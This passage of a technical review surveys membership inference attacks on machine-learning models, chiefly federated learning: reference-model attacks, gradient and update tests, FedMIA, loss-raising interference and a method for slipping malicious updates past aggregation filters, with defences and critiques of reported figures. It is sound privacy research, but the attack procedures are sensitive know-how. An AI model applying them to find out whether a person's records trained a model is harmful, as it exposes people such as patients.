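With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA had an AUC of 0.686, against 0.532 for offline LiRA. With two, RMIA reached 0.701, against 0.640 for the full version of LiRA. The difference nearly vanished when both attacks had 254 reference models, with RMIA at 0.723 and LiRA at 0.720. At least as measured by AUC, RMIA's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer reference models. Extra models still help it identify members confidently. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it identified 1.2% of members with one reference model and 4.3% with 254.

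RMIA uses fewer models than LiRA but needs plenty of data. In a test that queried the target model once per record, its AUC was 0.587 with 25 comparison records and 0.683 with 2,500. *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes LiRA as too resource-intensive for most realistic scenarios and notes that RMIA compensates for using fewer models by making more queries. RMIA was also much weaker against a model trained on ImageNet, which is about 20 times the size of the CIFAR datasets. With one reference model, it identified 0.06% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

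### Stronger attacks from 2025 and 2026

LiRA and RMIA score each candidate record separately. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker with a large pool of candidates can do better by considering them together. The attacker first runs LiRA and picks out the records that are nearly certain to be members or non-members. The attacker then trains a new set of reference models, all of which include those members and leave out those non-members, so they resemble the target model more closely. The attacker repeats this process up to ten times.

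On CIFAR-100, cascading raised LiRA's true positive rate from 23.2% to 36.7% at a false positive rate of 0.001%, but it also increased the running time from 10 to 71 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. The benefit depends on having many candidates. On MNIST, the attack identified 0.77% of members when applied to 60,000 candidates together, but only 0.12% when applied to them one at a time.

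The proxy attack is for an attacker who has to train the reference models before knowing which records to test. No reference model has trained on the candidate record, so the attacker instead uses the models' confidence on similar records that some of them did train on.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, reduced the computation needed by training ten reference models to reproduce the target's confidence scores. These models show how a model very like the target scores records it has not trained on. Training them further on a selected set of records shows how the scores change when a record is included. On CIFAR-10, the attack took 6.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 143 hours for the proxy attack, and identified more than twice as many members at a false positive rate of 0.001%.

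The table gives true positive rates at that false positive rate on CIFAR-100. Both sets of tests used the same network design, ResNet-50.

| Attack | Tests of cascading and proxy attacks | Tests of the imitative attack |
|---|---|---|
| *Reference models trained after seeing the candidates* | | |
| LiRA | 23.15% | 5.41% |
| LiRA with cascading | 36.74% | not tested |
| Imitative attack | not tested | 8.52% |
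| *Reference models trained beforehand* | | |
| RMIA | 2.73% | 0.11% |
| Proxy attack | 5.90% | 0.89% |
| Imitative attack | not tested | 2.10% |

In each set of tests, the new attacks beat the older ones. But LiRA identified four times as many members in one set as in the other, and the proxy attack nearly seven times as many, so the target models must have differed in ways that affect leakage. The cascading attack identified 36.74% of members, but this doesn't show that it is stronger than the imitative attack, which identified 8.52% in a test where LiRA also did much worse. For the same reason, a developer can't use any of these rates to estimate leakage from a different model.

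### Attacking a finished federated model

All these attacks use the finished model's confidence scores, so they work the same way whether the training records sat in one database or in ten hospitals. Anyone who can query the model and see its scores can try them. Withholding the scores makes the attacks harder, but some variants need only the top answer. A successful attack shows that some client held the record, but not which one.

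A participating client is better placed than most outsiders to train reference models because it knows the model's design and training settings and has records of the right kind. However, its records may not resemble the other clients' records. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA caught fewer members when the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the reference models trained on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. The proxy attack also weakened in a similar test. A hospital that treats mostly children would probably face the same problem when attacking a model trained largely on adults. Using a different network design for the reference models than for the target usually mattered less. In one test against a publicly available CIFAR-10 model, it lowered LiRA's true positive rate from 5% to 4%.

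Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Res-MIA*, avoid reference models altogether. Their attack, designed for images, rests on the idea that a model relies more on fine detail to recognise pictures it trained on than to recognise new ones. The attacker repeatedly reduces a picture's resolution, enlarges it to its original size and queries the model again. A steep fall in confidence suggests that the picture was a member. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct label, because the score follows the confidence in whichever answer the model gave for the original picture:

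score = (confidence in the original − confidence in the most degraded version) ÷ number of steps

The target was a global model that ten clients had trained by federated averaging, each using 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. The model classified about 85% of new photographs correctly. The test used 1,000 members, 100 from each client, and 1,000 non-members.

| Attack | AUC | Accuracy | False positive rate when catching 80% of members |
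|---|---|---|---|
| Res-MIA | 0.88 | 81% | 19% |
| Loss threshold | 0.75 | 69% | 38% |
| Entropy (how spread out the confidence scores are) | 0.68 | 64% | 45% |

The AUC was between 0.86 and 0.89 for every client's photographs. However, the clients' data were evenly divided, so the test doesn't show whether the attack works equally well when clients' data differ.

Res-MIA compares the model's confidence on each picture with its confidence on a degraded copy, so every record has its own baseline. Unlike LiRA's baseline, this one cannot show how confident the model would have been without training on the picture. If the model recognises some animal mainly by its fur, degrading the picture could reduce confidence just as steeply for a new picture as for a member. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki compared Res-MIA only with other attacks that need no training, so its strength relative to LiRA or RMIA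 is unknown.

Part of the method's description is also hard to reconcile with the results. Five halvings reduce a picture 32 pixels wide to an effective resolution of one pixel, which becomes a single flat colour when enlarged. The score depends only on the first and last pictures, so the method of enlargement should make almost no difference to it. Yet the AUC was 0.88 when the enlargement copied pixels and 0.72 when it blended neighbouring ones. Either the final pictures kept more detail than the description implies, or the procedure differed in some other way. The reported advantage over the loss threshold therefore needs independent replication.

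Even taken at face value, the results show that the attack performs well on average but is not precise. Its false positive rate is 19%, so most of the records it flags would be non-members wherever members are rare. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki did not report how many members the attack catches at a very low false positive rate, and with 1,000 non-members they could not have measured a rate below 0.1%.

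## Inferring membership from gradients and model updates

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient of the loss on any record, which shows how the model would have to change to fit that record better. A small gradient suggests that the model was trained on the record. In federated learning, anyone who sees a client's update can also check whether the record's gradient appears to be part of it.

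### The size of a record's gradient

Training moves the parameters against the gradient until further steps bring little improvement. By then the gradients of the training records add up to roughly zero, but individual gradients may still be large and cancel out. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, fitted to both 1 and 3, and the loss is half the squared error. Training settles at w = 2, where the two gradients are +1 and −1. A model with far more parameters than training records can usually fit every record closely, so each member's own gradient approaches zero. Training does not directly reduce a non-member's gradient, which tends to stay larger.

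In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr measured the gradients of a model trained on shopping histories. As training went on, the last layer's gradients shrank for members but not for non-members.

In the last layer of a typical classifier, each parameter links one feature, computed by the earlier layers, to one class. Its gradient is

(confidence in the class − target) × value of the feature

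where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The length of the whole last-layer gradient is therefore the length of the list of confidence errors times the length of the list of features. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 in the correct answer gives errors of −0.1 and +0.1, which have a combined length of 0.14. A confidence of 0.99 gives 0.014. If the features are equally long, the second record's gradient is a tenth the size of the first's, even though the model classifies both correctly.

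An attacker would see this difference in confidence scores but not in top answers alone. Anything more that gradients reveal must come from the features or earlier layers.

*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) also considers the gradient with respect to the record's own values. A large gradient means that a slight change to the record would make the model more confident, which may indicate a non-member.

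### Training a network to read the gradients

Nasr and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise members. For each record, it takes in:

- the gradient of the loss for the parameters of each layer
- the output of each layer, including the final confidence scores
- the loss
- the correct label

A separate small network processes each of these inputs, and a further network combines the results into one membership score.

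The attack network has to learn from records whose membership the attacker already knows. In the main CIFAR-100 tests, the attacker knew 25,000 of the 50,000 training photographs and 5,000 non-members. Few real attackers would know half of the training data, but with only 10,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members, the attack's accuracy against one model fell only slightly, from 75.1% to 73.2%.

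Another version requires no known members. The attacker starts with a mixture of members and non-members, reduces each record's inputs to a single number, and sorts the numbers into two clusters. The attacker then assumes that the cluster with the larger gradients contains the non-members. On the three CIFAR-100 models, this version came within about three percentage points of the main attack.

The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members. The CIFAR-100 models came from a public repository, so the researchers had no influence on the training.

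| Dataset and model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, confidence scores | Attack accuracy, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 99% | 44% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 89% | 73% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100% | 82% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas hospital records | 81.6% | 52% | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Shopping histories | 100% | 80% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

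The paper's introduction reports a larger gap for DenseNet, with 54.5% accuracy using confidence scores and 74.3% using gradients. The results section instead gives 67.7% for confidence scores, and the 2019 published version still contains both figures.

The higher figure is more plausible. DenseNet correctly classified all of its training photographs and 82% of new ones, so an attacker who answers "member" whenever the model is right would be correct 59% of the time. An attack that uses the full confidence scores should do at least as well, so gradients probably added about 7 percentage points rather than 20.

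By the same arithmetic, answering "member" whenever AlexNet classifies an example correctly would be right about 77.5% of the time, which is better than either attack in the table. Both attack networks must have missed evidence that was available from the model's top answers alone. The table therefore compares two particular attacks and doesn't measure how much information confidence scores and gradients contain.

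### Why later layers reveal most

Nasr and colleagues also attacked AlexNet using the gradients of one layer at a time. The attack's accuracy was 72.6% with the fourth-to-last layer, 73.5% with the third-to-last, 74.6% with the second-to-last and 75.1% with the last.

They attribute this pattern to what each layer does. Early layers extract simple features that are useful for almost any photograph, so they depend little on which photographs were in the training data. Later layers have more capacity and learn the complex relationships between abstract features and classes, which leaves more room to store details of individual records.

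The differences between layers are small, though, and using all four together gave 75.15%, essentially the same as the last layer alone. The layers seem to carry largely the same evidence, at least for this attack, so an attacker can save a lot of computation by using only the last one. *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez, 2025) takes this approach, using reference models and the last layer's gradients over several rounds.

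### Similar gaps, different leakage

DenseNet and ResNet had similar gaps between training and test accuracy (18 and 16 percentage points), but the gradient attack was right 74.3% of the time on DenseNet and 64.3% on ResNet. Gradient sizes also differed more clearly between members and non-members in DenseNet.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the generalisation gap is the wrong measure of leakage when the attacker has the parameters. They attribute the difference between DenseNet and ResNet to capacity, as DenseNet had 25.62 million parameters and ResNet 1.7 million. A larger model can learn a complex task well and still have room to memorise individual records. *Parameters or Privacy* likewise argues that models with many more parameters than they need may be more vulnerable to membership inference, even when they generalise well.

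The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the two networks also differ in design and in how closely they fit their training data. DenseNet classified every training photograph correctly, while ResNet got 11% of them wrong. The misclassified photographs probably still had large gradients, which would make them look like non-members. A fairer test would vary the number of parameters within one design and train each model to the same accuracy.

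### Looking for a record's gradient in an update

An attacker needs only the model to measure the size of a gradient. *Effective Passive Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Against Overparameterized Models* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2023) presents two attacks that also use a client's update. The attacker observes the traffic between the server and one client, changes nothing and has none of the client's private records.

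Suppose the client takes one step using all n of its records. The attacker divides the update by −η, where η is the learning rate, to obtain the sum of the records' gradients:

S = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

The attacker also has the global model the client started from, and uses it to compute the gradient g of a candidate record. The attacker must then decide whether g is one of the terms in S.

A sum doesn't normally reveal its terms, since 10 could be 3 + 7 or 4 + 6. But it can if the terms are vectors at right angles to one another. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align:

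cosine = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the inner product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles).

Li and colleagues observed that, in large networks that generalise well, the gradients of different records behave much like independent random vectors. In d dimensions, the cosine between two such vectors is typically about 1/√d from zero, so when d is large they are almost always nearly orthogonal. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation* (2023) uses the same fact to test for memorisation of whole clients. The method adds artificial clients that send random updates, then measures the cosine between each of those updates and the final model.

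If the gradients are exactly orthogonal and the record is a member, every term in the inner product of S and g vanishes except the product of g with itself, so S · g = ‖g‖². If the record is not a member, every term vanishes and S · g = 0. Both attacks rely on this difference.

The attacker computes the cosine similarity between S and g, which is ‖g‖ ÷ ‖S‖ for a member and 0 for a non-member. A value well above zero suggests membership.

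**Gradient difference.** The attacker subtracts g from S and checks whether the result is shorter:

‖S‖² − ‖S − g‖² = 2(S · g) − ‖g‖²

This equals +‖g‖² for a member, because subtracting g removes it from the sum, and −‖g‖² for a non-member, because subtracting g adds a new component in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose a client's three records have gradients (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Their sum is (3, 2, 1, 0), with a squared length of 14. Subtracting the second record's gradient leaves (3, 0, 1, 0), with a squared length of 10, so the difference is +4. Subtracting a non-member's gradient of (0, 0, 0, 2) from the sum instead gives (3, 2, 1, −2), with a squared length of 18 and a difference of −4. The cosine between the tested gradient and the sum is 0.53 for the member and 0 for the non-member.

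The gradient difference has a natural threshold of zero, but this threshold works only if the attacker scales the update correctly. Many training programs average the gradients in a batch instead of adding them. With 500 records of equal gradient size, an attacker who overlooked this would get a negative difference for members too. The cosine doesn't depend on scale, but the attacker has to choose a threshold for it, such as one that few known non-members exceed.

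Zhao and colleagues describe how part of the gradient can directly reveal the words in a training batch. Some language models store a separate list of parameters for each word, and the gradients of those parameters are all zero if the word does not occur in the batch. If a client sends an update after every batch, an attacker can learn which words the batch contained, but not necessarily which sentences they came from.

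### An idealised example

Suppose a client has 500 records whose gradients are orthogonal and have length 1, in a model with a million parameters. The sum of the gradients has length √500, or about 22.4, so the cosine between a member's gradient and the sum is 1 ÷ 22.4, or about 0.045. If a non-member's gradient points in a random direction, its cosine with the sum has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.001. The member's cosine is about 45 standard deviations above the non-member average of zero, and a threshold of 0.01 would separate members from non-members almost perfectly.

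With n records and d parameters, a member's cosine is 1 ÷ √n and the noise is 1 ÷ √d, so

signal ÷ noise = √(d ÷ n)

Members are easier to find when there are more parameters or fewer records. Li and colleagues found that their attacks worked better as they added parameters to the same type of network.

### How well the tests work

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran both tests in *FedMIA* to compare them with their own attack, which combines evidence from several clients and rounds. In their standard set-up, ten clients trained for 300 rounds, and the server tried to identify one client's records. The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, followed by the AUC. DermNet contains photographs of skin diseases.

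| Attack | CIFAR-100, AlexNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | DermNet, AlexNet | DermNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2%, 0.58 | 0.4%, 0.67 | 0.3%, 0.68 | 0.3%, 0.51 |
| Gradient size | 0.1%, 0.51 | 0.3%, 0.55 | 0.1%, 0.50 | 0.1%, 0.48 |
| Cosine similarity | 7.3%, 0.78 | 5.5%, 0.80 | 9.5%, 0.74 | 0.7%, 0.59 |
| Gradient difference | 20.5%, 0.61 | 15.1%, 0.65 | 5.6%, 0.89 | 17.9%, 0.66 |

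Inferring membership from gradient size alone was little better than guessing. This is consistent with the results of Nasr and colleagues, whose attack network used the whole gradient and learned from known members. Like a single threshold on loss, a single threshold on gradient size can misclassify examples, because an unusual member can have a larger gradient than an easy non-member.

Both tests that used the update usually identified far more members at a low false positive rate, but neither consistently outperformed the other. The gradient-difference test identified 20.5% of members on CIFAR-100 with AlexNet, although its AUC was only 0.61. When this test flags a candidate, the odds that the candidate is a member increase by a factor of about 200. If one candidate in 1,000 were a member, about 17% of flags would be correct.

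Under the idealised calculation, with 5,000 records per client and a million parameters, members' cosines should be 14 standard deviations above the noise. The measured AUC of 0.78 corresponds to a separation of only about 1.1 standard deviations, if both groups' scores follow normal distributions of equal width. Such distributions would put only about 2% of members above the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The cosine test identified 7.3% of members at that rate, so some members must stand out much more than the average separation implies.

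The tests were weaker still when clients jointly adapted an image generator and shared only embeddings, the lists of numbers that act as its prompts. On two datasets, cosine similarity had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.61, and the gradient difference had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. One possible reason is that embeddings have far fewer dimensions than a full network, so their gradients are less likely to be orthogonal.

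### Why real updates are harder to read

**Gradients share directions.** Training on two photographs of ships changes a model in some of the same ways, so their gradients are not independent. Even slight alignment can make members harder to distinguish from non-members when an update sums hundreds of gradients. In the example with 500 records, suppose every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.01, including pairs of a member and a non-member. A member's cosine with the sum is then 0.109 and a non-member's is 0.091, so the difference shrinks from 0.045 to 0.018.

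Alignment also varies between records. A typical ship that the client never had could easily align better with the update than an unusual one that it did have. A cut-off of zero on the gradient difference would also misclassify the non-member in this example, whose difference would be about +9. An attacker can compensate by comparing the candidate with similar non-members. *FRIDA* (2024), which uses privacy attacks to detect clients that contribute no real training, describes the cosine attack as comparing two normal distributions, one for members and one for non-members.

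Skewed labels can also mislead this test, since a high cosine similarity may only mean that the candidate belongs to the client's most common class. Zhu and colleagues note that if a client's data contains only one class, an attacker can do well using the label alone.

**The model changes during local training.** The attacker computes the candidate record's gradient at the global model, but the client uses that model only for its first step. Each later batch's gradients are computed at slightly different parameters, so the record's gradient may point in a different direction by the time the client uses it. More passes over the data don't necessarily help, because they also add the other records' gradients again. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of local passes from one to nine, a loss-based attack improved markedly, but a version of the cosine test averaged over rounds showed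 no clear improvement.

**Well-fitted records contribute little to the update.** The cosine between a member's gradient and the update is proportional to the gradient's length. If training has reduced one record's gradient to a tenth of the typical length, its cosine in the 500-record example falls from 0.045 to 0.0045. Fitting a member closely therefore makes its contribution to the update harder to find, even though its small gradient is stronger evidence of membership. This may help explain why the averaged cosine test became slightly less effective after about 200 rounds in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

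**Larger datasets help hide individual records but don't reliably protect them.** With a hundred times as many records, each member's ideal cosine falls to a tenth. Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2023) found in *Addressing Membership Inference Attack in Federated Learning with Model Compression* that attacks were less effective against clients with larger datasets. But Zhu and colleagues' attack remained effective as they increased the records per client from 500 to 5,000.

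The same calculation shows that membership is harder to infer when the attacker sees only the sum of many clients' updates. Suppose every client has 500 records, and a participating client can work out only the sum of the others' updates. With nine other clients, a member's ideal cosine is about 0.015, or 15 times the noise in a model with a million parameters. With 999 others, it is 0.0014, barely above the noise. A server that sees each client's update separately gets an ideal cosine of 0.045, however many clients take part.

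## Combining many rounds, comparing clients and interfering with training

A client usually trains on the same records in every round, but the starting model, the batch order and other random details change. A member therefore leaves a similar trace across updates, while much of the noise varies. An attacker who combines the rounds can detect traces too faint to see in any single round.

Suppose a member scores, on average, half a standard deviation higher than a non-member in each round. With one round, the AUC is 0.64. If the noise were independent from round to round, averaging the scores over 100 rounds would make it ten times smaller. Members would then score five standard deviations above non-members on average, and the AUC would exceed 0.999. Real attacks gain much less because part of the noise persists across rounds. For example, a photograph that a client does not have, but that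 closely resembles its data, will look like a member in every round.

### Four participants and five snapshots

Nasr and colleagues tested their gradient-based attack network on federations of four participants. The network processes five snapshots of the model together, so it can learn how the gradients and its other inputs change over time. On CIFAR-100, the snapshots came from rounds 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300, and each participant made one pass over its data per round. The attacker already knew 15,000 members of the training data and 5,000 non-members.

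| Dataset and model | Server, which sees each update | Participant, which sees only averages |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 85.1% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| Texas hospital records | 66.4% | 62.4% |
| Shopping histories | 72.4% | 65.8% |

The same kind of attack on a single, centrally trained DenseNet was right 74.3% of the time, about five percentage points less than the server's attack. On the hospital and shopping records, the server did slightly worse than an attacker with one centrally trained model, and Nasr and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Neither comparison isolates the effect of repetition, because the federated models also had different training data.

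A participant's attack weakens as the federation grows. On AlexNet, its accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. (For four participants, the paper gives 76.7% in this test and 73.1% in its main results, so differences of a few points mean little.)

The attacking participant's results on CIFAR-100 probably overstate the risk to a record that only one client has. Each participant trained on 30,000 of the dataset's 50,000 training photographs, so a typical member would have been in the data of about two of the attacker's three fellow participants. Averaging dilutes a record's effect on the shared model less when several clients train on that record.

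### Following one number over time

In *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, Zari, Xu and Neglia replaced the gradients with a single number per snapshot, the model's confidence in the record's correct label. A small neural network then uses the series of numbers to classify the record as a member or non-member. The table compares this attack with the one by Nasr and colleagues when a server attacks four clients training AlexNet on CIFAR-100.

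| Rounds observed | Nasr and colleagues | Zari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 57.4% | 64.0% |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| 100, 150, 200, 250, 300 | 85.1% | 89.5% |

The simpler attack did better in every row, although its attacker knew only 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members. It needed about a thousandth of the memory and about 6,700 arithmetic operations instead of 1.44 billion. The larger network also had access to the confidence scores, so it must have failed to use some of the evidence it had. On shopping histories, the larger attack did better, with 72.4% against 60.1% for the simpler one, so gradients can contain evidence that the correct label's confidence does not.

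Every row uses five snapshots, so the improvement down the table comes from observing later and more widely spaced rounds. Adding snapshots helped only a little. On the shopping data, going from five to 30 raised accuracy from 60.1% to 62.3%. On CIFAR-100, the last ten rounds gave 87.9%, slightly less than five snapshots spread over 200 rounds. Neighbouring snapshots probably contain much of the same evidence.

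An attacker who doesn't know the correct label can instead track how spread out the confidence scores are. When the attack used the last ten rounds, this lowered its accuracy from 87.9% to 78.6%.

The late-round figures come from a badly overfitted model that classified 99% of its training photographs correctly but only 36% of new ones. Stopping at round 25 would have limited the attack to 64.0%, but by round 50 it had already reached 82.2%.

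### FedMIA: using the other clients as a comparison

A server that watches one client over time still has to decide how high a score is suspicious for a particular record. LiRA answers this by training reference models. FedMIA, the attack that Zhu and colleagues developed, uses the other clients' updates instead, since most of them come from training without the record. The server needs no extra data, no known members and no change to the training process. The attack has three steps:

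1. For each client and round, the server reduces the update to one number that indicates how strongly it reflects the target record. One version uses the cosine similarity between the update and the record's gradient, and another uses the local model's loss on the record.
2. In each round, the server fits a normal distribution to the other clients' numbers, as an estimate of what the number looks like without the record.
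3. The server computes the probability that a draw from this distribution would fall below the target client's number. (For the loss, where members have low values, the direction is reversed.) It averages these probabilities over all rounds and flags the record if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the other clients' cosines for a record average 0.010 in each of three rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The target client's cosines are 0.025, 0.015 and 0.030, which are 1.5, 0.5 and 2 standard deviations above the average. The corresponding probabilities are 0.93, 0.69 and 0.98, and their mean is 0.87. For a record unrelated to any client's data, the mean would settle near 0.5 over many rounds.

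The table shows the percentage of members identified at a false positive rate of 0.1% in the standard ten-client set-up, and how much each kind of evidence adds to the one-round tests.

| Evidence | CIFAR-100, AlexNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | DermNet, AlexNet | DermNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, one round | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss, many rounds | 25.3 | 16.8 | 22.8 | 32.2 |
| Loss, many rounds and other clients (FedMIA) | 53.8 | 57.4 | 48.2 | 35.6 |
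| Cosine, one round | 7.3 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 0.7 |
| Cosine, many rounds | 54.7 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 19.9 |
| Cosine, many rounds and other clients (FedMIA) | 67.0 | 68.7 | 62.3 | 31.8 |

With the cosine, combining rounds produced most of the improvement, and comparing clients added another 12 to 25 percentage points. At a true positive rate of 67%, being flagged multiplies a candidate's odds of being a member by 670. If one candidate in 1,000 were a member, about 40% of flags would be correct.

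FedMIA's advantage is mainly in identifying members with confidence. On DermNet with AlexNet, an attack that followed the loss over many rounds had an AUC of 0.94, higher than either version of FedMIA (0.91 and 0.87). When clients shared only the embeddings for an image generator, FedMIA's cosine version identified just 3.0% to 4.5% of members.

#### More clients, more local passes and uneven data

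Adding clients protects against a curious participant, but it made the FedMIA attack stronger, probably because more clients give the server a better estimate of how non-members look. Smaller datasets may explain part of the increase, since thirty clients with no overlapping data can have at most about 1,670 CIFAR-100 images each, compared with 5,000 each in the standard set-up.

Increasing the number of local passes from one to nine also helped FedMIA considerably, as local overfitting would predict.

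Uneven data had the largest effect. With AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the cosine version identified 67.0% of members when labels were even, 83.1% when they were moderately skewed and 98.4% when they were strongly skewed. But with strongly skewed labels, simply following the loss over many rounds identified 96.2%, up from 25.3%. When such different attacks all come close to 100%, they are probably detecting which classes a client has rather than which photographs.

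#### Six defences

Zhu and colleagues tested six defences: adding noise to updates, sparsification (setting small entries to zero), mixup (blending pairs of images), sampling (training on part of the data in each pass), augmentation (altering images), and augmentation combined with sampling. They varied the strength of each defence and plotted the model's error against the attack's true positive rate. The hypervolume is the area between the best trade-offs on this plot and the worst possible outcome, so a smaller value means a stronger attack.

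| Defence | AlexNet, one-round loss | AlexNet, FedMIA (cosine) | ResNet-18, one-round loss | ResNet-18, FedMIA (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.354 | 0.270 | 0.434 | 0.297 |
| Sparsification | 0.353 | 0.309 | 0.431 | 0.300 |
| Mixup | 0.333 | 0.259 | 0.454 | 0.430 |
| Sampling | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.457 | 0.443 |
| Augmentation | 0.340 | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.569 |
| Augmentation and sampling | 0.342 | 0.336 | 0.582 | 0.574 |

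The hypervolume combines privacy and accuracy. The one-round loss attack identifies almost no members even without a defence, so its hypervolume is close to the model's best accuracy. The gap between that value and FedMIA's lower hypervolume is a better guide to leakage. By that measure, noise and sparsification left a large trade-off between privacy and accuracy, while augmentation combined with sampling left very little. Zhu and colleagues stress that even this combination did not remove all leakage.

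One version of FedMIA was the strongest attack tested in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and defence. The loss version was much less consistent. Against mixup on AlexNet, it was the weakest attack tested, with a hypervolume of 0.361, where higher values mean weaker attacks. The paper nevertheless cites this figure to support its claim that the loss version outperforms the other attacks against every defence on AlexNet.

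#### When clients' data overlap

FedMIA assumes that no two clients have the same record, but real federations can violate this assumption. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki point to earlier work on federations in which one person's data is spread across several organisations.

Step 2 discards any other client's number that lies more than three standard deviations above the other clients' average, since that client may have trained on the record. With ten clients, this filter can never discard anything, because none of the nine other clients' numbers can be more than √8, or 2.83, standard deviations from their average. The filter needs at least 11 other clients to detect one that has the record, and at least 21 to detect two with equally high numbers.

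Some overlap weakens the attack only slightly, though. If one of nine other clients also has the record, the gap between the target's number and the others' average shrinks, on average, to eight-ninths of what it would be without overlap. If three have it, the gap shrinks to two-thirds. A patient with records at two hospitals would remain exposed, but if every client had the record, no client's number would stand out.

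The choice of non-members in the tests matters more. According to Zhu and colleagues' appendix, the non-members were a tenth of the test photographs and a tenth of the other clients' training photographs. For CIFAR-100, that is about 1,000 photographs from outside the federation and 4,500 that another client had trained on. When another client has the record, that client's high number raises the comparison average and makes the target's number look low, so such records should cause few false alarms. If all the false alarms involved outside photographs, an overall false positive rate of 0.1% would be about 0.55% for those photographs. A server trying to find out whether Maria's record is in the federation at all would then be much less certain than the published rates suggest.

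In *United We Defend*, Bai and colleagues found that, without a defence, records from other clients look more like the target's members than outside records do. These records could mislead attacks that examine only the target client's model, which may exaggerate FedMIA's lead over such attacks. They also found that when only some clients use a defence, it can make those clients' members indistinguishable from outside records but easier to tell apart from undefended clients' records.

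### Provoking a reaction

Instead of waiting for a record to leave a trace, an active attacker can provoke one. The attacker changes the shared model so that its loss on the record rises, by moving the parameters along the record's gradient instead of against it:

altered parameters = parameters + γ × gradient of the record's loss

Here γ sets the size of the change. If a client has the record, its next round of training lowers the loss again. If no client has it, nothing in training specifically counteracts the change, and the record's gradient keeps growing as the attacker repeats the step. A participant can make the change through its update, and a server through the model it sends out.

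A server can also isolate a client by leaving the other clients' updates out of the model it returns, as in El Mestari and colleagues' experiment. Nasr and colleagues tested both methods.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, AlexNet | Texas hospital records | Shopping histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, passive | 72.2% | 73.1% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Participant, raising the loss | 76.7% | 76.3% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
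| Server, passive | 79.2% | 85.1% | 66.4% | 72.4% |
| Server, raising the loss | 82.1% | 88.2% | 69.5% | 75.4% |
| Server, isolating the client | 84.3% | 89.0% | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| Server, both | 87.3% | 92.1% | 71.7% | 82.5% |

The tests of raising the loss used 100 members and 100 non-members. With 200 records, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so some of the individual gains could be due to chance. But raising the loss improved accuracy on every dataset, for both the server and the participant.

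Interfering with training also made a participant nearly as accurate as a passive server on some datasets. On the hospital records, both were right 66.4% of the time.

### Hiding the interference

Many servers use aggregation rules that discard or limit unusual updates, to stop participants from damaging the model. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed to get past these rules. A malicious participant trains on the target records with wrong labels, which raises the loss on the correct labels. It then mixes the result with the gradients of ordinary, correctly labelled records, so that the direction of the combined update is no further from honest updates than they are from one another. A filter may then discard an honest client's update instead.

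They also propose a defence, Angular Trimmed-mean (ATM). The server computes each update's average angle to the others, drops the updates with the largest average angles and averages the remaining updates. The table gives attack accuracy with evenly distributed data and ten clients, one of them malicious. STL10 contains photographs of objects, and FER2013 contains facial expressions.

| Dataset | Passive attack, ordinary averaging | Raising the loss, ordinary averaging | New attack, ordinary averaging | New attack, ATM |
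|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 64.3% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 72.7% | 91.3% | 71.3% |
| STL10 | 61.7% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 82.7% |
| FER2013 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 93.3% | 78.6% |

ATM lowered the attack's accuracy by seven to 20 percentage points but left it far above guessing. The figures are favourable to the attacker because they come from the attack's best round, which a real attacker could not identify without knowing the answers, and because the malicious participant could see every honest client's update. In a test where ten of 50 clients were malicious and could see only their own updates, accuracy on the hospital records was 84.3% with ordinary averaging and 75.7% with ATM.

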